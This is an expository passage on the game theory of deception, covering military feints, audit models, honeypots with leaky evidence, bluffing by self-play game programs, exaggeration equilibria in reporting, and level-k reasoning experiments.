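The defender can't settle on ignoring the signal. If he did, the attacker would stop wasting troops on feints and send them all to the real target. The signal would then be accurate, and the defender would do better to follow it. For the same reason, a poker player can't settle on ignoring bets.

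The best feint depends on how well the defender can see:

- If the signal is noisy, a few troops are enough to confuse it. The attacker always feints, but always sends most of the force to the front that matters.
- If the signal is clear, only a large feint works. A large feint every time would fail, because the defender would simply infer the opposite of what he saw. The attacker therefore mixes, sometimes sending everything to the real front and sometimes sending more than half to the other one.

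In a simple case, the attacker cares about only one front and wants to outnumber the defender there by as much as possible. If the defender saw nothing, he would split his force and the attacker would have an advantage of 1/2. If the defender saw almost perfectly and the attacker always attacked openly, the defender would match the attack and the advantage would be zero. When the attacker mixes open attacks with large feints, the advantage is about 1/4. This is about 1/4 better for the attacker than always attacking openly against a defender who expects it, but about 1/4 worse than facing a defender who sees nothing. Against a defender who expects the mix, a feint gains nothing over an open attack, because the attacker mixes only if the two do equally well.

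A clearer signal doesn't always help the defender. Hendricks and McAfee prove that once the signal is clear enough to require mixing, further clarity helps the attacker, who then needs fewer troops to produce a false reading.

The audit model that Sobel describes has the same structure, with the receiver of a report auditing it instead of calling a bet. A lie breaks even when the receiver checks at a rate of B/P, where B is the sender's gain from a favourable report and P is the penalty for a false one, just as a bluff breaks even when the opponent calls half the time. The sender, in turn, has to lie at a rate that leaves the receiver indifferent between checking and not checking. In Sobel's version, good and bad news are equally likely, and the receiver chooses a number to match the state, 1 for good and 0 for bad, with a loss equal to the squared error. If a share f of favourable reports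 are lies, his best guess without checking is 1 − f and his average loss is f(1 − f). Suppose, to simplify, that every check lowers his payoff by 3/16. He is then indifferent when f = 1/4, so the sender reports one in three pieces of bad news as good.

But unlike a poker player's bluffs, these lies don't raise the sender's average payoff. A bettor profits when an opponent calls her winning hands, whereas a sender with good news earns B whether or not the receiver checks. The sender averages B/2, the same as if all reports were honest and believed. The receiver would lose nothing in that case, but now loses 1/8 on average. The lying continues only because a receiver who expected complete honesty would stop checking, and the sender would then gain by lying.

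### Decoys that leak evidence

A poker player can't check a bluff until the cards are turned over, but many real deceptions leave traces. Hespanha's model in *Application and Value of Deception* shows that the value of deception depends heavily on who controls the evidence. A defender places three units at two targets and may display or conceal each one. The attacker observes the targets, then strikes one. If the attacker sees exactly what the defender chooses to show, the defender gains nothing from showing anything, just as it would gain nothing from mere talk.

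Suppose the attacker has sensors that sometimes detect concealed units and sometimes miss displayed ones. The defender puts two units at one target and one at the other. In an invented example, the sensors detect activity at a target 30% of the time if it has two concealed units, 10% if it has one concealed unit and 70% if it has one displayed unit. If the defender always conceals every unit, a detection at one target suggests that it is the stronger one, so the attacker can strike the other. But if the defender displays the lone unit one time in three, the sensors detect activity at the weaker target 30% of the time as well (2/3 × 10% + 1/3 × 70%). The attacker then learns nothing from the sensors about which target is weaker, and the defender does as well as if the attacker had no sensors.

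The bluff works only if one displayed unit is easier to detect than two concealed ones. Otherwise the attacker should trust the sensors. Two units must also be an adequate defence. If the units are not much use unless all three are together, splitting them weakens the defence considerably, so the defender bluffs less often and the sensors remain somewhat useful.

*Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) applies a similar idea to computer networks. A honeypot is a decoy machine that has no legitimate users, so any activity on it reveals an intruder. Real machines are normally busy and honeypots quiet, but a defender can disguise either one by simulating activity on a honeypot or reducing it on a real machine. The intruder wants to attack real machines and avoid honeypots. In the worked example, the intruder's detector raises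 an alarm for 90% of disguised machines and 30% of undisguised ones.

The intruder's best response depends on how common honeypots are. If they make up less than 9% of machines, the intruder should attack everything. Between 9% and 19%, the defender makes every machine look busy. The detector raises an alarm on most honeypots, but the intruder should still attack, because most alarms come from real machines. Between 19% and 67%, both sides randomize. With 28% honeypots, the defender disguises about half the honeypots and 9% of the real machines. The intruder trusts a machine's appearance if there is no alarm, and distrusts it five times out of six if there is one.

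With these strategies, the intruder attacks each honeypot with probability 25% and each real machine with probability 75%, whether or not the defender has disguised it. One more disguise, like one more bluff in poker, would gain the defender nothing. But if the defender never used disguises and the intruder knew it, the intruder would attack every real machine and no honeypots.

The amount of lying is a poor guide to how well the receiver does. Suppose that attacking a honeypot and sparing a real machine are equally bad mistakes for the intruder, and that both sides randomize. With the detector above, 75% of machines look like what they are, compared with only 25% under a detector that catches 70% of disguises and gives 10% false alarms. In the numerical experiments of Pawlick and colleagues, the intruder did equally well with either kind of detector.

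They also found cases in which the defender gains when the intruder has a better detector. If 10% of machines are honeypots, an intruder with a poor detector ignores it and attacks every machine. An intruder with a good detector relies on it and sometimes leaves real machines alone. A few leaked clues can therefore help the deceiver by making a reckless opponent hesitate. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cyber Deception*, extend the approach to costly disguises and to intruders who stay in a network through many stages.

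### Programs that learned to bluff

In real games, nobody can calculate the best bluffing rates by hand, but programs can approximate them by playing against themselves. The poker program Libratus beat champion players at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that it won with aggressive "overbets" (bets larger than the pot), which were not part of top-level play at the time. This success fits the result that a bettor whose hand is either certain to win or certain to lose should bet as much as possible.

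The board game Stratego was much harder for programs than poker. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and a piece's rank stays hidden until it fights, so a weak piece can advance as if it were strong. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that learned the game entirely by playing against itself, at a cost of a few thousand dollars. In 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, Ataraxos won 15, drew 4 and lost 1.

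Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, and he had three weeks to look for weaknesses. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, considered this a large handicap for the program. A player who always bluffed in the same situations would have been vulnerable to such study. But strong play in Stratego requires a lot of randomness, and Niemeijer found no way to exploit the program's habits.

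The score reflects every part of the program's play, so it doesn't show how much the bluffing contributed. Sokota and colleagues also built a program for Barrage Stratego, a variant with 8 pieces a side in which good play involves more risk, bluffing and pretended weakness. It won all four of its 50-game series against three of the world's four top-ranked players.

Learning to bluff by self-play is difficult because the best rate for each side depends on the other's. If the program rarely bluffs, the copy it plays against learns to fold. Bluffing then becomes profitable, so the copy learns to call, and so on. Sokota and colleagues say that learning in such games tends to go in circles or become chaotic. Their main innovation was to reduce these swings by making smaller changes as training went on and gradually relaxing a constraint on how the program could play.

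Liar's Poker adds more opponents. Each player holds a few hidden digits, and players take turns bidding on how many of a particular digit they all hold together, such as "four 2s". Each must bid higher or challenge. If everyone else challenges a bid, the bidder can stand by it or make one new bid. A new bid may suggest that the first was a bluff. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) trained a program called Solly on small versions of the game and tested it against people who had played for high stakes on Wall Street in the 1980s and 1990s.

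In three-player games, Solly rebid in about 33% of hands and its human opponents in about 8% each. Experienced players had long thought that so much rebidding was unwise. Solly won an average of 0.17 units a hand, but the standard error was 0.15 over only 100 hands, so the result doesn't establish that Solly was better than its opponents. It does suggest that frequent bluffing of this kind isn't the mistake experienced players thought it was.

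Solly also beat two OpenAI language models from 2025 at the two-player game, winning 60% of 1,000 hands against GPT-4.1 and 55% against o3. Both models chose bids by estimating the likely digits and generally assumed that nobody was bluffing. GPT-4.1 never used the option to rebid. The assumption that nobody was bluffing can't explain all of their losses, because o3 calculated the odds more carefully than GPT-4.1 and did better.

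Opponents could still exploit Solly's own bluffing. Dewey and colleagues trained other programs to beat a fixed copy of Solly, and in the two-player game these programs won about 0.12 units a hand. In the three-player game, similar programs won about 1 unit a round against an early version of Solly and about 0.25 against later ones. Even a perfect equilibrium strategy, which guarantees a minimum result in a two-player game, would not do so with three or more players, because a player can lose when two opponents both depart from the equilibrium.

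## Why do agents keep exaggerating when nobody is fooled?

Exaggeration continues even when it misleads nobody because an agent who stops alone is at a disadvantage. Readers of inflated recommendation letters can subtract the inflation and arrive at the truth, but if one referee stopped inflating, they would still discount her letters, which would hurt her candidates. Bluffing can be much harder to see through, since a poker player may know exactly how often his opponent bluffs and still not know which bets are bluffs.

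### The trap in one equation

Suppose a sender knows the quality q of something and reports q + x, where x is the exaggeration. The sender's payoff is the receiver's belief about the quality, minus a cost of c × x²/2. The cost could come from fines, from the work of faking evidence or from a bad conscience. Because x is squared, small exaggerations cost very little and large ones a lot. The receiver expects an exaggeration of y and subtracts it, so the sender gets

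(q + x − y) − c × x²/2

A little more exaggeration raises the receiver's belief by the same amount, but the sender loses c × x times that amount by adding it. The sender therefore does best with x = 1/c whatever the value of y, and exaggerates just as much to a suspicious receiver as to a trusting one. In equilibrium the receiver expects this, subtracts 1/c and ends up believing exactly q. The table shows the results when c = 1.

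| Situation | Receiver's belief | Cost of exaggerating | Sender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| All exaggerate by 1; receivers subtract 1 | q | 0.5 | q − 0.5 |
| One sender is honest; receivers still subtract 1 | q − 1 | 0 | q − 1 |
| All are honest; receivers believe them | q | 0 | q |
| One sender exaggerates by 1; receivers believe it | q + 1 | 0.5 | q + 0.5 |

When everyone exaggerates, each sender does 0.5 better than if it alone were honest, but 0.5 worse than if all senders were honest. Shared honesty doesn't last because, as the last row shows, each sender can gain 0.5 by exaggerating once receivers believe reports. Senders also do 0.5 worse on average than if they all stayed silent and receivers assumed that every item was of average quality. Receivers do better than under silence because they learn the quality of each item.

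The exaggerated reports are lies, but they don't deceive in Sobel's sense, since no other message would give the receiver a more accurate belief. A literally true report would deceive the receiver, who would subtract an exaggeration that wasn't there.

If a lone sender exaggerates by 0.9 instead of 1, her payoff falls by only 0.005. If all senders did the same and receivers adjusted, each sender would gain 0.095. But receivers set their discount by how much senders generally exaggerate, so she can't get that gain by herself.

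The downside of exaggerating also makes the reports informative. Without it, no fixed discount would recover the truth, as in the cheap-talk example of Sally, the job applicant.

### Managers who inflate earnings

The economist Jeremy Stein described this trap in a model of the stock market, where managers who care about share prices sacrifice good investments to raise current profits even though investors see through it. Many economists had argued that managers wouldn't do this, but in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, Stein (1989) calls it a fallacy to say that "since managers can't systematically fool the market, they won't bother trying".

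In his model, investors use this year's earnings to forecast later ones. Managers can raise this year's earnings at the expense of next year's, for example by neglecting customers or charging prices so high that they lose market share. Outsiders can't distinguish these choices from ordinary changes in costs and sales. Managers start with the choices that reduce next year's earnings least, so each further dollar added this year takes more from next year than the last.

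Suppose that shareholders require a return of 10%, that investors expect a fifth of any change in earnings to be permanent, and that a manager is about to sell a tenth of his shares. If he raises this year's earnings by $1 a share, he receives $1 a share in dividends. Investors expect another $0.20 every year, which adds $2 to the share price, or $0.20 for each share he owns, since he sells only a tenth of them. He bears nine tenths of next year's cost, and bears it a year later. He will therefore give up as much as

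$1.20 × 1.1/0.9 = $1.47

of next year's earnings for another $1 now. In other words, he rejects hidden investments that would return less than 47%, although shareholders would want any that returned more than 10%.

Investors know this and correct for it, so the share price is right on average, but the company still misses out on the investments its managers turn down. If managers didn't sell shares and cared only about long-run earnings, they would make every investment that returned more than 10%.

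The effect is hard to test because the investments most at risk don't show up in company accounts. Some economists had pointed out that share prices rise when companies announce new investments, and concluded that the market doesn't discourage investing. Stein replies that if managers accept only exceptionally profitable projects, each announcement is especially good news, so prices would rise in his model too.

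He offers one suggestive case. The semiconductor company Analog Devices financed young technology firms through a subsidiary, and their losses didn't appear in its income statement. After a 1985 change in accounting rules forced it to report those losses, its yearly investment in such firms fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while its spending on in-house research kept growing. We would expect this if the company cared about reported earnings, but it is only one company and may have had other reasons.

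Stein's approach follows the economist Bengt Holmström's career-concerns model of 1982, republished in 1999. In the model, employers judge a worker's ability by his output, which he can raise by working harder. They allow for the effort they expect, but he can't relax, because they would mistake the drop in output for lower ability. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrected some of the model's mathematics and found qualitatively the same results.

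In both models, the agent knows no more than the market about the underlying quality and hides only an action. But Holmström's worker inflates his results by doing useful work, which can benefit his employer, while Stein's managers inflate theirs by damaging the company.

### Scales with a top

In a model by Kartik and colleagues, a sender wants the receiver to believe that quality is b higher than it really is. The sender loses the squared distance between the receiver's belief and that ideal, plus k times the squared exaggeration. If quality has no upper limit, so that the sender can always claim a little more, the model has an equilibrium in which the exaggeration approaches b/k as quality rises and the receiver still works out the exact truth.

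Real scales usually have a top. A teacher, for example, can't give more than an A. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) shows that exaggeration then destroys information, however costly it is to lie. Each sender has to claim more than slightly worse senders do, so the better ones reach the top of the scale and all make the same claim.

Suppose that quality and claims both run from 0 to 1, all qualities are equally likely, b is 1/4 and k is 1. Solving Kartik's equations for this case gives a cut-off at about 0.66. Senders below it make claims of up to about 0.90, from which the receiver can work out their exact quality. The top third all claim 1, and the receiver infers that their average quality is 0.83. Without a lying cost, claims would convey nothing with this much conflict, so the cost leaves the receiver much better informed, though still unable to tell senders in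 the top third apart.

When the penalty for lying is smaller, more senders claim to be perfect. If b is 1/2, senders of every quality do so once k is 1/4 or less, and the receiver learns nothing. A very large penalty keeps reports close to the truth.

Some evidence suggests that people behave as if they lose something by lying, even when nobody fines them. De Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) ran an experiment in which senders could use free messages, give up money to support their claims, or do both. Senders preferred free messages, and began to give up money only when their interests diverged more from the receiver's. Kartik's model, which assumes that senders lose something by lying, fitted the results best.

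### Listeners who take claims literally

In a second model by Kartik and colleagues, lying carries no penalty, but agents still exaggerate because a share of listeners take every claim at face value. A stock analyst, for example, may want the market to value a company at b more than it is worth. If the credulous share of investors is a, she exaggerates by b/a. When b is 1 and one investor in ten is credulous, she exaggerates by 10. The other nine subtract 10 and reach the true value, the credulous one overestimates by 10, and the average valuation is 1 too high, as she wanted.

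She achieves this however few investors are credulous, because she can mislead a smaller group more severely. If she instead has one listener who may or may not be credulous, she exaggerates by the same amount, but the listener usually believes less than she would like and occasionally believes far too much. The table gives her average losses, measured as squared distances from her ideal.

| Audience when b = 1 | Exaggerates by 10 | Honest alone | All honest and believed |
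|---|---|---|---|
| A crowd, one tenth credulous; she cares about the average response | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| One listener, with a 1 in 10 chance of being credulous | 9 | 109 | 1 |

With either one listener or the crowd, an agent does far better by exaggerating than by being the only honest one. But exaggerating is better than everyone being honest only with the crowd. With one listener, it would be better only if the listener were more likely than not to be credulous.

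Kartik and colleagues add that the sender has reason to exaggerate even if the single listener is not credulous, as long as the sender thinks the listener might be. Exaggeration can therefore continue when nobody is fooled.

### Separate penalties for lying and for deceiving

These models treat words as exact: an honest sender can state the quality and no more. The accounting scholars Jeremy Bertomeu and Edwige Cheynel drop this assumption in *Truth and Deception*. Their example is a professional résumé. An applicant knows her ability, but a truthful résumé can only list credentials such as degrees and grades, which may flatter her or do her an injustice. The literal truth is therefore her ability plus an error, which they call language noise. She knows the error and the employer doesn't. Her payoff is

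belief − (c/2) × (report − literal truth)² − (e/2) × (belief − her own estimate)²

The first penalty is for lying. The second is for deceiving, so it depends on how far the employer's belief differs from what she knows. With e = 0 and no language noise, this reduces to the one-equation model.

Bertomeu and Cheynel look for equilibria in which the employer's belief rises in a straight line with the report. The table applies their formulas to a simple case in which the applicant knows her ability exactly, and ability and language noise each have a variance of 1. Remaining uncertainty is the share of the variance in ability that the employer can't explain after reading the report.

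| Lying cost c | Deception cost e | Average exaggeration | Remaining uncertainty | Applicant's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.13 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 28% | 0.38 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.91 | 1% | 0.86 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.05 | 48% | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 9.1 | 1% | 4.2 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 99 | 0.01% | 49 |

With only a lying cost, the applicant reports her credentials plus a constant, and passes on all of the language noise. A higher c reduces the constant but gives the employer no more information. A deception cost gives her a reason to correct for the noise, by reporting more than her credentials if they understate her ability and less if they overstate it. The employer then responds more strongly to the report, so the applicant also exaggerates more. The deception cost doesn't restrain this extra exaggeration, because the employer expects it and subtracts it.

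A higher lying cost keeps the report closer to the literal truth, which reduces exaggeration but also brings back the noise. How much the employer learns depends on the ratio of e to c, so he is equally well informed in the third and fifth rows, although the exaggeration is ten times as large in the fifth.

If c approaches zero while e stays the same, the report becomes fully revealing, but exaggeration and the applicant's losses grow without limit. When c is exactly zero, nothing ties the report to the truth, and the only linear equilibrium is babbling. Informative reports must then be vaguer, revealing only which interval the truth lies in, as in Crawford and Sobel's model.

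Bertomeu and Cheynel warn against taking the limit literally, and note that a sender facing such losses would probably refuse to communicate. The result also requires a scale without a top, whereas on Kartik's bounded scale everyone moves towards the highest claim as c shrinks. The model has a second equilibrium too, in which the employer reads higher reports as worse news. This equilibrium turns into babbling as c approaches zero, and when c is small the applicant prefers it.

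### Penalties that would make exaggeration stop paying

In the one-equation model, raising the penalty parameter c from 1 to 4 reduces exaggeration from 1 to 0.25. A sender's gain from exaggerating, compared with being the only honest one, falls from 0.5 to 0.125, and so does its loss compared with everyone being honest. Senders as a group should welcome the harsher penalty, because they exaggerate so much less that they lose less in total. But exaggerating still beats being the only honest sender at any finite c, because a small enough exaggeration incurs almost no penalty.

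A penalty that applies in full to even the smallest exaggeration would work better. Suppose c is 1 and every false report also brings a fixed fine of more than 0.5. A sender can never gain more than 0.5 by exaggerating, so honesty is each sender's best choice even while receivers keep discounting reports.

Such a fine works only if words can express the truth exactly. In the résumé example, strict literal honesty would end exaggeration but leave the employer with half of his original uncertainty, and a fine would punish applicants for correcting misleading credentials.

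In the one-equation model, punishing only deception doesn't reduce exaggeration and makes it harder to stop. If c and e are both 1, senders still exaggerate by 1. They deceive nobody, so they avoid the penalty and get q − 0.5. If just one sender reports honestly, the receiver still subtracts 1 and believes q − 1. That sender loses another 0.5 for deceiving him and gets q − 1.5. A sender therefore gains 1 by exaggerating instead of being the only honest one, compared with 0.5 without the penalty.

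Eilat and Neeman study free talk with a penalty for senders who depart from what receivers expect. They find that in Crawford and Sobel's setting, a higher penalty has the same effect as a smaller conflict of interest, so talk becomes more informative. It doesn't become more literal, because the penalty holds senders to whatever custom receivers already expect.

Bertomeu and Cheynel find that, when lying and deception are penalized separately, punishing deception heavily and lying moderately keeps receivers almost fully informed with the least loss to the sender. In the résumé example, the best lying penalty is c = 1, and the applicant's loss approaches 1 as the deception penalty e increases. Linking the two penalties works much better. The link raises the total penalty when the lie and the receiver's error point in the same direction and lowers it when they point in opposite directions,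 as when an applicant overstates her credentials and the employer still underestimates her. With c = 1, e = 100 and the strongest link that never turns the total penalty into a reward, the average exaggeration is 0.09 and the employer's remaining uncertainty is about 1%. The applicant loses only 0.004, compared with 0.86 for similar accuracy under separate penalties.

Such a scheme would be hard to run because an enforcer would have to know what the sender knew and what the receiver believed. American securities regulators can punish a material misstatement without showing that any investor relied on it, whereas courts usually tie damages to the loss it caused. Conscience might deter some deception, but Elmshauser, Friedman and Jo point out in *Deception Aversion* that many experiments document an aversion to lying, while there is little evidence of an aversion to deceiving.

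Another approach is to reduce what senders gain from a good impression. If the sender in the one-equation model cared half as much about the receiver's belief, she would exaggerate half as much and waste a quarter as much doing so. Financial firms can weaken the incentive to exaggerate by separating their analysts from the bankers who profit from favourable reports. In Crawford and Sobel's model, a firm would choose separation itself, because the conflict of interest only makes its advice less informative. Kartik and colleagues argue that a firm with credulous clients may not, because it profits from misleading them. A law requiring separation would protect those clients without affecting sophisticated investors, who can already decode the advice.

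## Does deception pay when some agents doubt too little or too much?

A few credulous listeners are enough to keep exaggeration profitable, even when everyone else discounts it correctly. Suspicious listeners make mistakes too. If there are only two possibilities, a listener who expects a lie may believe the opposite of what he is told, and then the sender can mislead him by telling the truth.

### Reasoning a few steps ahead

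Level-k models describe agents who start from a naive picture of the other side, follow this chain of thought for k steps, usually only a few, and then stop. For games in which one player sends a message, Crawford starts from a sender who tells the truth and a receiver who believes the message. He argues that people first take in a message's literal meaning, even if it comes from an enemy, and only then think about the motives behind it. With two possible messages, the levels are as follows.

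| Level | Sender | Receiver |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tells the truth | Believes the message |
| 1 | Lies, because level-0 receivers believe | Inverts the message, because level-1 senders lie |
| 2 | Tells the truth, because level-1 receivers invert | Believes the message, because level-2 senders are truthful |
| 3 | Lies, because level-2 receivers believe | Inverts the message, because level-3 senders lie |

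The pattern repeats without end, so you can't decide whether to believe an enemy just from knowing that he wants to mislead you. You also can't tell from a single response how far someone has reasoned. A general who acts on a false message may be credulous, or he may have expected a double bluff.

People seem to stop reasoning after very few steps. *Outguessing and Deception in Novel Strategic Situations* (Crawford, 2004) describes an experiment by Rosemarie Nagel in which 15 to 18 people each guessed a number from 0 to 100, and the guess closest to half the average won a prize. If everyone reasoned without limit, they would all guess 0, but nobody did. The guesses bunched around 25, 12.5 and 6.25, which are one, two and three steps from a naive average of 50. Crawford reports that 20% to 50% of a typical population reasons at level 1, or one step, with smaller shares at each higher level.

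### Two deceptions that won the smaller prize

Crawford wanted to explain why the deceivers in the Calais and Huarong Road stories won in the less valuable of two places. The Allies drew the Germans to Calais and landed in Normandy, although an undefended Calais would have been worth more to them. Kongming's campfires lured Cao Cao into an ambush on the Huarong Road, and in Crawford's version of the payoffs that capture was worth 2 to Kongming. Luring Cao Cao onto the easier Main Road and capturing him there would have been worth 3, because Kongming gained an extra 1 by waiting on that road.

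Both the Allies, who lied, and Kongming, who told the truth, misled an enemy and then won in the less valuable of two ways. If they expected their deceptions to work, why didn't they reverse them? The Allies, for example, could have feinted at Normandy and landed at Calais, the more valuable target.

In the novel, Cao Cao cites a military text that recommends a show of force where one is weak, so he takes the fires as a sign of weakness. Kongming reasons one step further than Cao Cao and uses the tactic of "letting weak points look weak and strong points look strong", which works only against someone who expects the opposite.

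Equilibrium theory doesn't help much with the Normandy landings. If both sides reason perfectly, the Germans ignore signals that take no resources to send, and the historical outcome is one that the two sides' random choices sometimes produce. Hendricks and McAfee's model explains why a general would commit troops to a feint. But Crawford (2001), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, objects that it treats the two fronts as interchangeable, so it can't explain why the Allies feinted at Calais rather than Normandy. He also thinks that faking an army takes too few resources for the model to fit.

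### A population of limited and perfect reasoners

In Crawford's own 2003 model, sending a signal still doesn't reduce the sender's payoff, but the players no longer all reason perfectly. In his main example, an undefended Normandy is still worth 1 to the Allies, but an undefended Calais is worth 1.4. Without a signal, Allies who reasoned perfectly would get an average payoff of 1.4/2.4, or about 0.58.

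Level-k Allies all land at Calais, the larger prize, because those who think about the Germans' response expect to have misled them. Some are liars, who announce Normandy, and the rest are truth-tellers, who announce Calais. Level-k Germans are either believers or inverters. Each side also has some sophisticated players, who know how common each type is and play an equilibrium among themselves, taking the level-k players' behavior as given.

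The table shows what happens with one invented set of shares.

| Type | Share of its side | Plan | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allied liars | 60% | Announce Normandy, land at Calais | +0.70 |
| Allied truth-tellers | 20% | Announce Calais, land at Calais | +0.28 |
| Sophisticated Allies | 20% | Announce Calais, land in Normandy | +0.80 |
| German believers | 50% | Defend the announced beach | −1.04 |
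| German inverters | 20% | Defend the other beach | −0.28 |
| Sophisticated Germans | 30% | Defend Calais | −0.20 |

A sophisticated German who hears "Normandy" knows that the message comes from a liar, so he defends Calais. If he hears "Calais", it is equally likely to come from a truth-teller, who will land there, or from a sophisticated Ally, who won't. His expected loss is 1 × 1/2 if he defends Calais and 1.4 × 1/2 if he defends Normandy, so he defends Calais, knowing that he will be wrong half the time.

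Sophisticated Allies can exploit this by announcing Calais and landing in Normandy, which beats both the believers and the sophisticated Germans, who together make up 80% of the defenders. If they announced Normandy and landed at Calais, they would beat only the believers, for an average payoff of 1.4 × 0.5 = 0.70. Normandy is the better target, even though it is worth less, because the sophisticated Germans leave it undefended.

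A sophisticated Ally gains from deception by all three measures. Announcing its true destination would earn it at most 0.50, so it gains 0.30 over lone honesty. It gains 0.80 over shared honesty, because an honest announcement that the Germans believed would earn nothing. It also gains about 0.22 over the value of the game without talk. Believers bear most of the losses. Inverters lose less than they would in the game without talk, but only because truth-tellers are rare. Their average loss is 1.4 times the share of truth-tellers, so doubting too much would lead to large losses if most level-k Allies told the truth.

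It is debatable whether the sophisticated Germans are deceived. They lose when the Allies land in Normandy, but after hearing "Calais" they correctly give a Normandy landing a probability of one half. If the Allies had honestly announced Normandy, the sophisticated Germans would have taken them for liars and been certain of a landing at Calais. By Sobel's definition, the feint deceives only the believers. The abstract of *Lying for Strategic Advantage* likewise describes rational players who exploit limited reasoners "but are not themselves fooled".

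Assuming three believers for every inverter and three liars for every truth-teller, Crawford calculates that the feint at Calais is the equilibrium if believers make up less than 58% of the Germans and sophisticated players less than 26% of the Allies. If there are more believers, sophisticated Allies do better by feinting at Normandy and landing at Calais, where they beat only the believers. Crawford said in his 2019 lecture that no sensible equilibrium has sophisticated senders trying for the larger prize, but his 2001 equations allow this one. He considered such a high share of believers less realistic.

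When sophisticated players are common on both sides, talk becomes irrelevant again. Suppose they make up 60% of each side, and 30% of Germans are believers and 10% inverters. Of the sophisticated Germans, 47% defend Calais after hearing "Calais" and 81% do after hearing "Normandy". In both cases 58% of all Germans defend Calais, the same as in the game without talk, so no announcement can help the Allies. The sophisticated Allies randomize in a similar way, and players of every type get the same average result as they would without talk. Even believers do no worse, because the sophisticated players on their side cancel out their mistakes.

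Crawford says that the real events were much more complex, and he doesn't offer the model as military history. The two stories are also weak evidence for the model, since one comes from a novel and he chose both because they fit the pattern.

### How far people exaggerate, and how far they believe

In a laboratory experiment reported in *Pinocchio's Pupil* (Wang, Spezio and Camerer, 2009), 36 students at the California Institute of Technology played a simple version of Crawford and Sobel's game. The sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and sent a number from 1 to 5 to the receiver, who then chose a number from the same range. The receiver wanted to match the true number, while the sender wanted the choice to exceed it by a bias of 0, 1 or 2, which varied from round to round. Each player's payoff was 110 points minus 20 × d^1.4, where d was the distance between the receiver's choice and that player's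 ideal. Both players knew the payoff rules.

The students changed partners after each of the 45 rounds, so every round was close to a one-off meeting. The table compares their results with the payoffs implied by the payoff rule if the sender stays silent and the receiver always chooses 3, and if the sender is honest and the receiver believes the sender.

| | Bias 0 | Bias 1 | Bias 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
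| Correlation between true number and message | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Correlation between true number and choice | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| The same in the most informative equilibrium | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Sender's average points | 101.3 | 73.3 | 43.3 |
| Sender's points under silence | 80.9 | 72.8 | 49.0 |
| Sender's points if honest and believed | 110 | 90 | 57.2 |
| Receiver's average points | 101.3 | 86.9 | 80.6 |
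| Receiver's points under silence | 80.9 | 80.9 | 80.9 |

With a bias of 2, the only equilibrium is babbling, but the students' messages still carried some information and receivers responded to them. With a bias of 1, equilibrium messages can at most separate the number 1 from the rest. The students' messages also distinguished between higher numbers, although receivers' choices followed the true number less closely than in the best equilibrium. In both cases, senders were more truthful and receivers more trusting than they could be in equilibrium.

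The extra information helped receivers little. When the bias was 2, they earned no more than they would have by ignoring every message. They would have done best against the senders they faced by choosing 3 after hearing "5" and 2 after anything lower, but many trusted high numbers too much.

Exaggerating was profitable for a single sender, who did best against these receivers by adding 2 to the true number when the bias was 1 and always saying "5" when the bias was 2. As a group, however, senders earned almost no more than they would have by staying silent when the bias was 1, and about 6 points less when the bias was 2. They earned about 14 to 17 points less than if all senders had been honest and believed. Some of this gap probably comes from ordinary mistakes, since players also fell about 9 points short when they had no conflict of interest.

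Wang and colleagues matched 16 senders in this part of the experiment to a type, and only one told the truth. Four reasoned at level 1, three reasoned at level 2, four made the best reply to the receivers' actual behavior, and four followed the equilibrium plan. A level-1 sender with a bias of 1 reports 2 when the true number is 1 and 3 when it is 2, so a receiver who discounts these exaggerated messages correctly can still learn a lot from them.

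Guilt could also make senders hold back, though one result counts against this. When the bias was 2, senders who looked more at the receiver's payoffs exaggerated by 0.88 on average, compared with 0.71 for those who looked less. We would expect the opposite if concern for the receiver were restraining them. Wang and colleagues also found that senders' pupils widened more after bigger lies, which could reflect either guilt or mental effort.

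The senders' eye movements revealed much more than their messages did. Senders looked about five times as long at the payoffs for the true number as at those for any other number. A statistical model that combined messages with eye movements identified the true number 71% of the time when the bias was 1 and 62% when it was 2, compared with about 42% and 22% for the receivers. But the senders didn't know that anyone would use their eye movements to predict the number. If they had known, they could have looked elsewhere.

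### Truths told in order to mislead

Sutter tested whether people deceive by telling the truth, as Kongming did. In his experiment, 285 pairs each played a game once. Option A paid the receiver more, and option B paid the sender more. Only the sender knew the payoffs. The sender told the receiver either that A was better for the receiver or that B was, and the receiver then chose an option. Before learning the choice, senders said which option they expected the receiver to pick.

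| Sender's gain from B | Receiver's loss from B | Lied | Told the truth, expecting disbelief | Told the truth, expecting belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1 | €1 | 44% | 25% | 31% |
| €1 | €10 | 35% | 28% | 36% |
| €10 | €10 | 59% | 32% | 9% |

If we count only lies as deception, 41% of senders were honest when they had €10 to gain. But most of those who told the truth expected the receiver to do the opposite of what they recommended.

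Expecting disbelief doesn't prove that truthful senders meant to deceive, because some may have told the truth on principle. To check this, Sutter ran the experiment again with teams of two or three and filmed the senders' discussions. Only about a quarter of the 68 sending teams lied. Another 37 told the truth and expected disbelief, and 34 of these argued that the truth would earn them more because the receivers would assume the opposite. The teams that noticed this reasoning could go on forever all settled on the truth.

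The double bluff, telling the truth in the expectation of being disbelieved, usually failed. Individual receivers followed 72% of messages, whereas senders who attempted the double bluff expected them to follow only about a third. When €10 was at stake, receivers followed 74%. If they followed true and false messages equally often, a lie earned €12.40 on average and the truth €7.60, so a sender who told the truth because they overestimated receivers' suspicion gave up €4.80 on average. Receiving teams were more suspicious than individuals but still followed 59% of messages.

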